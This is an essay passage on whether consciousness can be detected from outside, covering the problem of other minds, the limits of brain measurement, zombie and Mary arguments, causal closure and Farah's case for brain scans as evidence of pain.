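# Whether consciousness can be detected from outside: other minds and the limits of brain measurement

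## The question and the ideas it rests on

In this dispute, philosophers and neuroscientists use "consciousness" to mean experience, or phenomenal consciousness. This is what it is like for someone to see, feel or think something, as opposed to the brain processing that goes with it. Each person experiences only their own consciousness, and the dispute is over whether anyone can detect someone else's from outside, by watching behaviour or recording a brain. Some philosophers and scientists hold that no outside measurement could detect it, however complete. Others reply that doctors already detect it in patients who can neither move nor speak.

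One such patient was Kate Bainbridge, a 26-year-old schoolteacher from Cambridge, England, who fell into a coma after a flu-like illness inflamed her brain. Within weeks she was opening and closing her eyes again, but she responded to nobody, and her doctors declared her vegetative, meaning awake but unaware. In 1997, four months after that diagnosis, the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and the intensive-care doctor David Menon showed her pictures of her friends and family in a positron emission tomography (PET) scanner, which follows an injected tracer to map where the brain is using oxygen or sugar. Owen recalls in Scientific American's *How Doctors Peer into the Minds of Vegetative Patients* that her brain activity closely resembled that of healthy, aware people seeing the faces of loved ones. It included activity in the fusiform gyrus, a region at the back of the brain that helps people recognise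 faces.

So Owen and Menon had learned that Kate's brain still processed faces, but not whether she consciously saw them. Highfield (2018), in *Freeing people caught between life and death*, reports that researchers at the time debated whether the response was a reflex or a sign of consciousness. Kate later recovered enough to say that she had sometimes been aware. She described a raging thirst and pain that the staff believed she could not feel, and said that when she cried out, the nurses took it for a reflex. She did not remember the scan, however, so her testimony is strong evidence that she had experiences during those months but almost no evidence about whether she was conscious during the scan.

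### Presence, content and character

Arguments about cases like Kate's go wrong when people confuse three questions. The question of presence is whether the person is having any experience at all at the time. The question of content is what the mental state or brain signal is about, such as a face, a word or a tilted line. The question of character is what the experience is like for the person who has it. A sleeper who wakes sure that she was dreaming, but cannot say of what, can report that she had an experience but not what its content was. Two people who look at the same tomato and both call it red agree on content, but the red may still look different to each of them.

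The PET scan gave evidence about content. Inferring presence from it requires assuming that a brain processes faces or words only when its owner experiences them, and Owen's group found reason to doubt that. They sedated healthy volunteers with propofol and played them speech, along with speech-like noises that contained no language. The speech areas responded just as strongly as when the volunteers were awake, and Owen concluded that a normal response to speech is not a reliable sign of awareness. But the researchers assumed that the sedated volunteers had no experience, and Kate's doctors had assumed the same about her and been wrong, at least some of the time. Propofol is a much better reason for the assumption than a bedside examination, but it is still an assumption about presence that did not come from the scanner.

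A paper can slide from one question to another within a few lines. *Emotional Processing of Personally Familiar Faces in the Vegetative State* (Sharon, Pasternak and colleagues, 2013) begins by remarking that subjective emotional experience in vegetative patients remains largely unexplored. It then tests whether the patients' brains can still process outside stimuli selectively. That is a good question and a scanner can answer it, but it is different from the question of what the patients experience.

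### The problem of other minds

Hardly anyone doubts that other people have experiences. The problem of other minds is to explain what justifies this confidence. A person ordinarily knows that they are in pain without consulting any evidence, but knows that someone else is in pain only from what that person says and does. The philosopher Alec Hyslop, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, traces the whole problem to this "asymmetry in respect of knowledge".

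A. J. Ayer argued that the asymmetry is not a technical shortcoming that some future device will fix. If telepathy worked and one person came to share another's toothache, the toothache she felt would be her own, and she would still have to infer that the other person had one too. Telepathy, Ayer wrote, is "no better than the telephone". He contrasted this with knowledge of the past. Someone who missed an event because she was born too late might have been born earlier, "but it is not an accident that one is not someone else".

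The philosopher Anita Avramides distinguishes between thin and thick doubts about other minds. Thin doubts are the everyday kind, such as whether a friend is hiding her anger or a doctor has misjudged how much a patient hurts. The thick doubt is whether other people have any experience at all, or only move as if they did. It corresponds to the question of presence, which philosophers have mostly discussed as an exercise, but which was a medical question in Kate's case.

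The traditional answer is the argument from analogy: others resemble me in body and behaviour, I have experiences, so they probably do too. John Stuart Mill gave its classic statement in 1865, when he asked by what evidence he knew that the "walking and speaking figures" around him had sensations and thoughts. Applied to a burnt hand, his reasoning runs like this:

1. In his own case Mill observes a chain of three links. Something happens to his body (a flame touches his hand), he has a feeling (pain), and he does something that others can see (he cries out).
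2. He knows, again in his own case, that the flame produces the cry by way of the pain and would not produce it otherwise.
3. In other people he observes the two outer links, the flame and the cry, and finds that one follows the other as regularly as in himself.
4. Something must therefore connect the outer links in other people. Either it is a feeling like his, or it is something else and they are automata.
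5. To suppose a feeling is to extend a rule that he already knows to hold. To suppose anything else is to bring in a second mechanism for which he has no evidence.

Mill compared this to Newton's treatment of gravity. Newton identified the force that holds the planets in orbit with the force that makes an apple fall. To do so, he only had to show that he needed no other force, not rule out every other conceivable one.

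The argument depends heavily on step 2. A nerve circuit through the spinal cord pulls a hand back from a flame before the person feels pain, so at least some of the behaviour that goes with pain is not caused by it. Hyslop warned that similar behaviour in two people does not guarantee a similar cause, since the other person's behaviour may have a purely physical one. He recast the argument to rely instead on the principle that like causes have like effects. If physical states of my body cause my experiences, then the same physical states in you should cause the same experiences in you. This version relies on similar bodies rather than similar behaviour, and a later section, on brain states as direct evidence of experience, applies it to the brain.

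The standard objection is that the inference starts from one case. John Dupré finds an argument that goes from one observed person to billions "hardly deserving of the title". Someone who had seen only one hard rectangular object, a radio, would be wrong to conclude that all such objects make noise. Dupré thinks the worst problem is that the observer cannot find out whether the sample is typical. The question is whether experience is peculiar to me or widespread, so treating my own case as representative assumes the answer. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard likewise argues, in a short textbook treatment, that nobody can legitimately generalize to many cases from a correlation in a single, apparently unrepresentative one.

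Ayer defended the argument on the grounds that it rests on many instances, since each of us has observed our own feelings and behaviour together countless times. Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, concedes that this defence fails because all those instances come from one individual, but replies that the objectors have mistaken the type of inference. Someone who generalises about swans needs many swans. Someone who argues by analogy reasons that A and B share several properties and B has a further property, so A probably has it too. The strength of the analogy depends on how similar A and B are in the respects that matter, not on the number of cases. Even a generalisation can sometimes rest on a single sample. A chemist who measures one lump of gold need not measure a thousand others, because lumps of gold vary so little.

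I think most readers would grant that this shows an inference from one case need not be worthless. It is less clear that it justifies inferring other people's experience from one's own. Chemists can generalize from a single lump of gold because they have a theory of what makes something gold, which they built by examining many samples of many substances. Nobody has examined a second sample of experience in that way. Benham acknowledges this difficulty, calling it the problem of relevance. A person and the table she sits at are both three-dimensional and the same distance from San Diego, but nobody concludes that the table is conscious. Dismissing those similarities as irrelevant already requires some idea of which features go with experience. Benham replies, correctly, that all inductive reasoning faces this problem, but that does not make it any smaller here.

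Not everyone accepts that we infer the existence of other minds. In a 1918–19 paper excerpted in the Aristotelian Society's *Duddington and Our Awareness of Others' Minds* (2025), the philosopher N. A. Duddington held that we know other minds as directly and immediately as we know physical things. Duddington thought it ridiculous to suppose that a two-year-old who sees that her mother is angry has first compared her mother's voice with her own. This is a persuasive account of family life, but it helps less with a hospital patient whose face shows nothing. Mill's argument has trouble with such patients too. He relied on two signs of feeling, a body like his own and behaviour like his own, and Kate had the first without the second. A brain scan matters to the problem of other minds because it gives us another way to compare a silent patient with someone who speaks.

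### What the instruments record

How much further brain measurement can go depends on what the instruments detect. Three kinds of instrument matter most for the evidence in later sections, and each misses most of the brain's activity.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain and needs no injection. It registers changes in blood flow, which lag behind neural activity by seconds. Its spatial resolution is also coarse. *Cortical and white matter mapping in the visual system* describes a clinical examination of a woman who could no longer recognise faces, in which the scanner imaged her brain in slices 3 mm thick. The best-mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 16,000 identified neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). At that density, a cube 3 mm on a side holds more than 400,000 neurons,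 and fMRI yields one number for all of them. Research scanners with stronger magnets can work below a millimetre, but each measurement still covers thousands of neurons.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next, far faster than fMRI, but it measures the combined signal of large groups of neurons in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. It picks up little from deep structures and locates activity less precisely than fMRI. A major practical advantage is that researchers can use it at the bedside.

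Electrodes implanted in the brain can record the spikes of individual neurons, the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal. The electrodes typically reach only a few hundred to a few thousand cells along their path, out of some 86 billion neurons in a human brain. In humans, researchers can use them only in clinical settings and in very small volumes of tissue.

A complete record of brain activity would have to combine the whole-brain coverage of fMRI with the single-neuron precision of an electrode, and no one has made such a record for any animal. Zanichelli and colleagues require that it capture individual spikes from more than 90 percent of an organism's neurons at the same time. Researchers have come closest in the larval zebrafish, where they can record about 80 percent of the brain, and in the worm *C. elegans*, where they can record about half of the nervous system, but the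 imaging in both cases is usually too slow to detect single spikes. In mice, they can record about a million neurons, roughly 1 percent of the brain. Hundreds of chemical signals also modulate electrical activity, and existing sensors can track only a small fraction of them.

In 2011, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording proposed that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles about every 7.4 years. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021) revisits this forecast. At that rate, going from 3,000 neurons to a whole human brain would take about 25 doublings, or some 180 years. Optical methods in animals have advanced faster, so this figure is not a prediction, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording whole mammalian brains at single-neuron resolution to remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future.

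None of this supports the view that experience is undetectable. That view concerns a perfect record of the brain, and its truth doesn't depend on whether such a record exists, so better scanners will not refute it either.

### Neural correlates and the four positions

Most neuroscientists who study consciousness look for its neural correlates, a more modest goal than detecting consciousness outright. The neural correlates of an experience are the smallest set of brain processes that together suffice for it, meaning that whenever those processes occur, so does the experience. Requiring the smallest set excludes whatever merely keeps the brain running, such as its blood supply.

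Researchers usually search for a correlate of consciousness by holding the stimulus fixed while the experience varies. In the procedure described in *Consciousness Under the Spotlight* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2024), they show a picture so briefly or faintly that volunteers see it on about half the trials. They then compare brain activity on the trials when people say they saw it with activity on the trials when they say they did not. The differences are candidates for the correlate. Researchers sort the trials by report, meaning any deliberate signal by which people say what they experience, in words or with a button. Any problem with the reports therefore affects the correlates found this way. Jimenez and colleagues define correlates as sufficient for "bringing about" consciousness, but comparing seen and unseen trials shows only what accompanies it.

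Everyone in the dispute would like a device that Jimenez and colleagues call a "consciousness-meter", which would turn first-person experience into a reading any observer could see. They say that nobody has one and that they cannot yet conceive of a feasible way to build it. Participants in the dispute take four positions on what to conclude from this.

On the black-box view, no outside measurement can detect experience, not even a complete record of the brain. Others hold that brain states are direct evidence of experience, at least as good as the behaviour people rely on every day. Others think that scientists can measure consciousness, but only indirectly, using bridging principles, which are assumptions that link something measurable, such as what people report, to experience. And some hold that once science has explained everything that people perceive, say and do, there is no hidden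 experience left for measurements to miss.

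## The case that perfect brain measurement would miss experience

The best-known arguments for the black-box view try to show that an outside observer with every imaginable instrument would still miss something. In *Monadology*, begun in 1714, the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asked readers to imagine a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a person could walk into it as into a mill. Leibniz thought the visitor would find parts pushing on one another but nothing that explained a perception.

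Leibniz's mill argument is less decisive than it sounds, because failing to spot something among a machine's parts does not show that the parts leave it out. A visitor to an enlarged laptop would see only switches opening and closing, even while the laptop was playing chess. Leibniz also meant the argument to cover more than experience. He defined a perception as a state in which something simple represents many things at once, and he thought people have perceptions they are unaware of. Engineers now build machines that represent their surroundings, and they can explain how the machines do it, so the argument has lost its force for representation. It keeps its force for feeling, since a visitor to the mill could trace every wheel, learn how the machine distinguishes roses from tulips, and still have no idea whether it smells anything.

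### The sleeper who holds no secret

The physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, a pioneer in the study of electricity in nerves, thought that science would never explain consciousness. *Reconsidering the ignorabimus* (Pecere, 2020) describes the lecture in which he said so, given on 14 August 1872 to the most important scientific society in the German-speaking countries. Du Bois-Reymond, then rector of the University of Berlin, praised the progress of science but named two things he thought it would never explain: the nature of matter and force, and consciousness.

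In *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, du Bois-Reymond imagined an observer, rather than a visitor, with "astronomical knowledge" of a thing. This observer knows the position and motion of every part so exactly that they can calculate the thing's state at any past or future time, as astronomers do with the planets. In principle, they would need only the positions of all the parts at three instants separated by vanishingly short intervals. They could compare how the parts move in the two intervals to find the forces on them, and work out the rest from those forces.

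Du Bois-Reymond argued that astronomical knowledge of a muscle or a gland would explain everything about it except what matter and force ultimately are, because contraction and secretion are movements of matter and the observer would know them all. An observer with the same knowledge of a brain would know which atoms move in which nerve cells when a person enjoys music or has a raging pain in the face. But they would find only matter in motion, and du Bois-Reymond saw no conceivable connection between such motions and the fact that someone feels pain or smells a rose. He supported this with the law of the conservation of energy, which physicists had formulated a generation earlier. He reasoned that motion turns into other motion or stored energy, so the physical cause passes completely into the physical effect and leaves nothing to produce a sensation.

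Du Bois-Reymond's best illustration is a sleeping person. While the sleeper is not dreaming, an observer with astronomical knowledge of the brain understands them completely. When the first faint dream image appears, the sleeper becomes incomprehensible, because the observer can calculate the motions of the atoms as well as before but cannot explain the dream from them. Researchers have since matched some sleepers' brain activity to the dreams they later described (see the section on brain decoders). Du Bois-Reymond would have welcomed these matches but would not have thought they explained the dreams.

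The physicist John Tyndall had argued in 1868 that people lack the "intellectual organ" needed to pass from the physics of the brain to consciousness, and that evolution might one day supply it. Du Bois-Reymond thought the limit did not come from human intelligence. He argued that even a mind like the one Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined, able to calculate the whole universe, could not get from the physics to consciousness, and he concluded *ignorabimus*, "we will not know."

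### Two worlds, a bat, Mary and a zombie

Friedrich Lange, a philosopher who defended the lecture, asked his readers to imagine two worlds with the same history, in which people make the same gestures and sounds. One is our world, and in the other everything runs like an automaton and nobody feels or thinks anything. The same formula describes both worlds, and in a passage Pecere quotes, Lange concluded that exact research could not distinguish them.

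Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that someone could know everything about a bat's echolocation, brain and behaviour without knowing what it is like to be a bat. Any observer can learn those facts, he thought, but the bat's experience exists only from its own point of view.

Jackson (1982), in *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, described Mary, a scientist confined to a black-and-white room who learns every physical fact about colour vision through a black-and-white monitor. When she gets out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Jackson argued that the physical facts were therefore not all the facts. Jackson (1986), in *What Mary Didn't Know*, made clear that he was using "physical" in a wide sense, so more neuroscience would not have helped her.

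In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) imagined his zombie twin, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself that has no experience. It wakes up, pays attention to things and reports its inner states exactly as he does. He argues that this description contains no contradiction, though he doesn't think such creatures exist or could exist under the actual laws of nature.

Two of these four cases, which people often cite together, concern what an experience is like. Nagel assumed that bats have experience, and Mary knows that people outside her room have colour experiences. The bat researcher and Mary don't know what those experiences are like. A doctor who has never had a migraine is in Mary's position with every migraine patient, and can still diagnose them. Only Lange's worlds and Chalmers's zombies cast doubt on whether experience is present, so the black-box view has to rest mainly on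 those two.

### Explaining, observing and detecting

Explaining a person's pain would mean showing, from the facts about their brain, why there has to be pain and why it feels as it does. Observing it would mean perceiving it directly, as one sees a bruise. Detecting it would mean finding out reliably, by any method, that it is there. Something can be detected without being explained or observed. Sailors detected the earth's magnetic field with compasses for centuries before anyone could explain it. Nobody has observed the earth's core, but seismologists detect it from the way earthquake waves bend as they travel through the planet.

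If A. J. Ayer was right about telepathy, nobody can observe another person's experience in this sense. Joining two people's brains might seem to get around his argument, and the section on comparing experiences between people asks whether it would. Du Bois-Reymond thought he had settled whether anyone can explain experience. The black-box view is a claim about detecting experience, so his lecture doesn't support it.

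Emil du Bois-Reymond granted nearly everything that someone hoping to detect experience from outside would need. He held that certain brain events always, and hence necessarily, accompany mental ones, and he thought it would be a great triumph to know which motions of which atoms go with which sensation. He concluded that if someone reassembled Julius Caesar, atom for atom, as he stood at the Rubicon, the copy would have the same sensations, ambitions and memories as the original. He even used anatomy to test whether a mind is present. He would not attribute minds to plants, because they have no nervous system, and he said that anyone who believed in a soul of the universe would have to show him a brain of the right size somewhere in space, supplied with warm blood.

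Other scientists of the time also accepted that brain activity and consciousness are correlated, but denied that the correlation explained consciousness. The English biologist Thomas Huxley thought that consciousness arising from irritated nerve tissue was as unaccountable as the Djinn appearing when Aladdin rubs his lamp. Even so, someone who has observed such a correlation repeatedly can use it to predict consciousness without being able to explain it.

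The black-box view also requires that nobody outside could ever find out which brain events go with which experiences. Du Bois-Reymond came close to this when he described the motions of the brain's atoms as a dumb show that Laplace's mind could watch without understanding. Lange agreed with him about explanation but thought this was a mistake. He argued that if Laplace's mind had feelings of its own to go by, it could trace the atoms' motions to the looks and gestures they cause, and would soon read the motions directly, as a telegraph clerk learns to take a message from the clicking of the lever. Du Bois-Reymond changed the wording in a later edition.

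### The argument, premise by premise

The strongest argument that measurement cannot detect experience, and not merely that it cannot explain it, runs like this:

1. Every measurement of a person yields physical facts and nothing else.
2. Physical facts do not entail experience. The same facts would hold of a zombie.
3. To detect one thing by measuring another, an observer needs the measured facts to entail it, or else needs an independent check that the two go together.
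4. Nobody has an independent check on another person's experience.
5. So no measurement can detect another person's experience.

It is easy to leave out the claim that nobody has an independent check, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

The premise that measurement yields only physical facts is true in one sense, since a scan is a set of numbers in a computer and a spoken answer is a pattern of sound waves. But a physical reading can carry information about something other than itself, as the length of a mercury column does about the temperature of a room. People who think an experience is identical to a brain process, the reply that the next section considers, will also accept the premise, because they think a complete list of physical facts would already include the experience, described in physical terms.

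Philosophers have spent most of their effort on the claim that physical facts do not entail experience. Chalmers's best argument for it, which Pecere finds logically identical to du Bois-Reymond's, starts from the premise that physics describes how things are arranged and how the arrangement changes. From truths about arrangement and change, one can deduce only more truths about arrangement and change. The fact that something hurts is not a truth of that type, so nobody can deduce it from physics. Secretion, by contrast, can be deduced from physics because it is just matter moving out of a gland.

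Many physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, accept that nobody can deduce experience from the physical facts but deny that anything about the world follows from this. People can imagine water without hydrogen, but no such water exists. Perhaps zombies are like that, and people can imagine them only because they think about their own pain in one way and about nerve cells in another. On this view, Mary learns no new fact when she sees red. She gains a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew, or an ability to recognise and imagine red. Chalmers replies that water is a poor comparison, because someone who knew all the physical facts could work out that there was water in the lakes. Jackson later became a physicalist himself, and The Philosophers' Magazine's *Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist* takes its title from his change of mind.

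This debate matters less for detection than its size suggests. If Chalmers is right that zombies involve no contradiction, then a brain scan cannot prove by logic alone that somebody is in pain. The scan could still be good evidence of pain, because evidence rarely entails what it supports. A fossil is good evidence that a dinosaur existed, even though it is logically possible for the fossil to exist without the dinosaur.

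So the argument depends on the demand for entailment or an independent check, and that demand is too strict as it stands. Seismologists infer that the earth has a core because a core explains how earthquake waves bend, though no one has gone there to check. People detect many things by their effects, and if experience had effects on the body, people could detect it that way too. A defender of the black-box view therefore has to add that experience has no such effects, which makes Du Bois-Reymond's point about energy essential to the argument.

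Each person does have an independent check, but only on their own experience. The philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined an "autocerebroscope", a device that would let people watch the currents in their own brains as they occurred. A neuroscientist with a toothache could use it to see which activity came and went with the pain. A thousand neuroscientists could do the same and compare notes, but each would have directly checked only one person and would have to take the others' word for the rest. This is a good research programme if their word counts as evidence. Otherwise, each of them is reasoning from a single case, with the same difficulties as the argument from analogy. A consciousness meter could not replace the missing check, since anyone who built one would have to test it against somebody's word.

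### What happens to a person's own word

The further claim that experience has no bodily effects creates a problem for anyone who makes it. Suppose a woman burns her hand and says it hurts. Nerve signals travel from her hand to her brain, and other signals travel to her lips and tongue and make her speak. If these physical causes are sufficient, and the pain is something additional that has no effects, she would have said the same words without the pain. Her words are then no better evidence of experience than a scan of her brain.

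Chalmers's zombie twin also writes a book about consciousness, with the same arguments, and is certain that it isn't a zombie. Chalmers calls this the paradox of phenomenal judgment and gives it a chapter of *The Conscious Mind*. He answers that people do not know their own experiences through a reliable mechanism that connects the experience to the belief. If they did, he argues, they could never be certain that they are conscious, because they could not be certain that the mechanism was working. Since they are certain, he concludes that they must be acquainted with their experience more directly. The philosopher Tim Bayne objected that the same doubt arises about acquaintance.

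Whoever is right about that, acquaintance with an experience can help only the person who has it. The woman with the burnt hand may know beyond doubt that she is in pain, but physical causes produced the words her doctor hears. She may not be able to rely on her own memory either. If her memory tomorrow depends on traces in her brain today, and the pain did not help to make those traces, she would remember a pain whether or not she had one.

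What people say about their pain could be a reliable sign of it even if the pain has no effect on what they say. A falling barometer is a reliable sign of a storm, though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Similarly, perhaps a brain state causes the words and also produces the pain by a law of nature. Chalmers believes there are such laws.

If laws link brain states to experience, so that a patient's testimony tracks what the patient feels, then a brain scan would track it too. The brain state causes both the experience and the testimony, and a scanner measures that state more directly than a doctor who listens to the patient. A defender of the black-box view who relies on these laws to justify trusting testimony must therefore accept brain measurement as well, which leaves only the practical question of which brain states produce which experiences. A defender who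 rejects the laws can rely on neither, and Kate Bainbridge's account of her thirst would then be no evidence about whether she was ever thirsty. This position is consistent, and nobody can refute it from outside. But it is the problem of other minds in its most extreme form, and it is not a particular objection to brain scanners, since it equally rules out learning about experience from conversation.

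The remaining option is that experience moves matter in ways that physical causes alone would not. Lange pointed out that if a thought could push a single atom in the brain a millionth of a millimetre off the path that mechanics prescribes, Laplace's formula would fail. A complete record of the brain would then be the ideal place to look for experience, because it would show atoms departing from their calculated paths. The record alone would not show that experience, rather than some unknown force, was responsible, but researchers could measure the deviations and compare them with what people said they felt. Nobody has found such a deviation.

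### If the physical world is closed

This problem rests on the assumption that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause, which philosophers call the causal closure of the physical. *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice* (Kleiner and Hartmann, 2021) states the problem as a theorem about experiments. The paper defines a theory as obeying closure if the theory does not change the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines. Most theories of consciousness that scientists test obey closure in this sense, since they add claims about which brain events go with experience without changing those events.

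The argument starts from how experimental results are stored. Before anyone can analyse a result, it has to sit on a hard disk, travel down a cable from a button, or exist as ink or sound. The physical state of the store fixes the data, so two copies of a disk cannot hold different data unless some of their magnetic regions point in different directions. This applies to a volunteer's report as much as to a brain scan. Even if introspection is special, its result is physical once the volunteer reports it to the experimenter.

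Now let P be the set of all the physical events that natural science determines, whether or not anyone knows them yet. Let P₁ and P₂ be the sets of physical events to which two theories of consciousness are committed. Closure means that every event in P₁ and in P₂ also belongs to P, perhaps under a different description. Let d be the function that takes a set of physical events and gives the data that could end up on the storage device. Both theories have to include the device, since otherwise there would be no experiment. If a set already includes everything that fixes the data on the device, adding further events does not change the data. So

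d(P₁) = d(P) = d(P₂).

The two theories allow exactly the same results in every experiment. The argument does not require determinism, because d can give a range of possible results instead of one.

Suppose a volunteer looks at a very faint picture and says she saw nothing, although the visual areas of her brain responded to it. According to one theory, experience requires the brain to broadcast information widely, so she did not experience the picture. According to another, activity in the visual areas is enough, so she experienced the picture but could not report it. If both theories give the same account of everything that happened in her brain and of what she said, no further recording will show which is right.

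The theorem matters because theories of consciousness are supposed to differ over something other than physical events. It may look trivial when stated this way, since any two theories that agree on all physical events will agree on all measurements. Kleiner and Hartmann point out that temperature is different, although physicists also relate it to the motions of particles. Temperature has its own large-scale science, thermodynamics, and it figures in the statistics that describe the particles. Someone who changed the theory of how temperature relates to the particles would have to change those statistics too, so the rival theories would not be compatible with the same particles. The problem remains for people who identify experience with a brain process, since they still have to say which process it is.

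Even with this theorem, experiments on consciousness are useful, because theories of consciousness make claims about the brain that may be false, for instance about when activity spreads to the frontal lobes. Kleiner and Hartmann allow that experiments can catch these errors. But if closure holds, no experiment can test the step from an agreed set of brain events to the experience. An appeal to simplicity, like Mill's in the case of other minds, might favour one theory over another that fits the same data. Such an appeal is legitimate, but it is weaker than a failed prediction, and people disagree about which theory is simpler.

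Kleiner and Hartmann reject closure, the assumption that physical events have only physical causes, rather than conclude that experience is undetectable. They consider closure unscientific because it makes rival theories of consciousness untestable. In their view, either experimenters already assume, without admitting it, that consciousness affects physical events, in which case they should state how, or their results do not support their conclusions. A defender of the black-box view can accept the same theorem but keep closure, concluding that no experiment will ever decide between the theories. This position looks better supported, because the success of physics and physiology is evidence for closure, whereas the main objection to it here is that it would be inconvenient for a young science. But a direct test of closure would require a complete brain record, which nobody yet has.

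### Science from no point of view

In *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (June 2026), the cognitive scientist Love defends the black-box view without relying on closure or zombies. Love argues that scientific findings have to hold for any observer. An alien with no knowledge of Earth could arrive at the same account of an asteroid's path. Experience, however, exists only from the point of view of the one who has it. Love infers that whether something is conscious is not a scientific question, and that asking science to answer it is a category error that better instruments will not correct.

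Love anticipates the reply that physics also includes points of view. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, a system has its properties only relative to some other system. But the laws that connect these perspectives are the same for everybody and are not stated from any of them. No corresponding rule takes a researcher from a description of neurons to an experience.

Love also proposes testing a scientific claim about consciousness by replacing "consciousness" with "the Meaning of Life". If the result is absurd, the claim may have been absurd already. Surveys can show what people believe the meaning of life to be, and when they find life meaningful, but not what the meaning of life is. Similarly, Love thinks neuroscience can study the correlates of consciousness and how it breaks down under anaesthesia, but cannot determine whether anything has it.

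The comparison is less helpful than it seems, because there may be no fact about the meaning of life for a survey to miss, while there is a fact about whether a patient felt the surgeon's knife, and the patient was in a position to know it. Science needs methods and evidence that are open to everyone, but that does not mean everything it studies must be equally open. Whether Kate was thirsty depends on how things were for her, but the answer is the same for everyone. Love's definition of science does not settle the separate question of whether others can get evidence about her thirst.

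Love objects more strongly to existing measures. Integrated information theory equates consciousness with a quantity, Φ, that reflects how far the parts of a system work as a whole. The theory implies that a suitably connected power grid could have a higher Φ than a human brain. Love asks how anyone would check whether the grid was conscious, since it cannot report anything. He applies the same reasoning to machines that can talk. In 2026 the biologist Richard Dawkins declared Anthropic's model Claude conscious after talking with it for a couple of days, and critics ridiculed him. Love thinks both sides were treating whether Claude is conscious as a scientific question, when science cannot decide it.

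Love holds that science cannot settle the question for humans either, but he writes that pain is easier to assess than consciousness in a power grid because a person can report it. He says such reports provide a check on a proposed biological marker, though no marker can prove or disprove that somebody is in pain. If reports can check a marker, they carry some information about experience, and so does a marker that agrees with them. This information falls well short of proof, but the strict black-box view rules it out.

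Critics object that, on Love's account, nobody could say that a calculator is not conscious. He replies that people can say so with confidence, using analogy, behaviour, philosophical argument and what they know of how the calculator works, and that the lack of a scientific measure does not make the conclusion unreliable. But people learn about behaviour and mechanism from outside. If they can reach reliable conclusions about experience on that basis, they can detect its presence or absence, at least in easy cases. Love's disagreement with the scientists would then be over whether to call the result science.

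## The case that brain states are direct evidence of experience

Love allows that knowing how a calculator works can justify saying that it is not conscious. The neuroscientist Martha Farah went much further in 2008, arguing that a brain scan can be better evidence of another person's experience than anything the person says or does. Her concern was practical. Behaviour is a poor guide when doctors have to decide whether to give pain relief to brain-damaged patients who cannot respond, or when people have to decide how to treat animals.

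### Stubbed toes and indicator lights

Farah starts from the argument from analogy. When she stubs her toe, the injury causes pain and the pain makes her say "ouch". When Joe stubs his toe and says "ouch", she infers that he is in pain too. But Joe could be acting, or he could be a robot that feels nothing. Farah objects that the argument begs the question, because it assumes that "ouch" goes with pain in Joe as it does in her. This is too harsh, since someone who reasons from similar effects to similar causes infers Joe's pain rather than assuming it. The actor and the robot show only that the conclusion can be wrong, which is all Farah needs. Pain and a cry are separate events, and either can happen without the other.

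She compares behaviour to an indicator light. The oil light on a dashboard is useful, but it won't come on if its wire is cut, and a short circuit can turn it on when there is plenty of oil. Patients with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed, are like cars with a cut wire, and Joe the actor is like a car with a short circuit.

Farah then replaces "ouch" with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of each half of the brain, towards the front. She chose this region because it seems to be linked to suffering. Patients treated with morphine or hypnotic suggestion commonly say that they still feel the pain but mind it less, and both treatments act mainly on this region. It also becomes active when people empathise intensely with someone else's pain.

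Farah thinks pain is much more closely related to this activity than to saying "ouch", which pain merely causes. On her view, a scan is therefore more than another indirect sign of pain. She argues that the activity in Joe's brain either is his pain, as lightning is an electrical discharge, or cannot occur without it, so an observer can be as sure of the pain as of the activity. Farah (2008), in *That Little Matter of Consciousness*, makes the general claim that if a brain state goes with a mental state such as pain, anyone in that brain state must also have that mental state.

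### What the theories of mind guarantee

Farah says virtually every current philosophical account of mind and brain supports this principle, and she names identity theory, functionalism and supervenience. These three support it to very different degrees.

Identity theorists hold that experiences are brain processes. U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart developed the modern version in the 1950s. They granted that "sensation" and "brain process" differ in meaning, but argued that the two can refer to the same thing, as "lightning" and "electric discharge" do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* distinguishes between a strong and a weak form of the view. The strong form, type identity, holds that pain in general is one type of brain process. If that process is activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, anyone who finds it in Joe has found his pain,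 and Farah's argument fully succeeds.

On the weak form, called token identity, each particular pain is some particular brain event, but different pains, such as my toothache and yours, may be physically quite different types of event. This leaves a gap in Farah's argument, because learning that my pain this morning was a certain kind of brain activity does not establish that the same kind of activity in Joe is a pain.

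Functionalists hold that a state is a pain because of its causal role. Injury typically causes it, and it makes the person attend to the injury and try to make the pain stop. David Lewis argued that experiences are physical states, because an experience is defined by its causal role and physical states fill that role. But whether a physical state fills the role depends on what it is connected to. A transistor that amplifies a signal in a radio can work as a switch in a computer, and telling which it is doing requires tracing the circuit. Similarly, it may be impossible to tell what role an active patch of cortex fills without tracing its connections.

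Supervenience is the thesis that there can be no mental difference without a physical difference. Farah takes this to mean that the activity in Joe's brain cannot occur without pain. But supervenience guarantees only that a complete physical duplicate of a person in pain would also be in pain. Joe shares one active region with Farah and differs from her in many other ways, any of which might matter. She concedes part of this when she discusses animals. No two brains are identical, and she can only suppose that experiences become less alike as brains do, without knowing which differences matter or how much.

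So her principle is true on all these theories if "brain state" means everything relevant about the brain. Only type identity extends the principle to a single region, and only if that region is the right one.

### Why imagining zombies may prove little

If zombies were possible, the principle would fail even for a complete brain state, because a zombie would have all the brain activity of a person in pain but feel no pain. Chalmers argues that zombies are conceivable and that whatever is conceivable is possible. Many identity theorists accept that zombies are conceivable but deny that this makes them possible.

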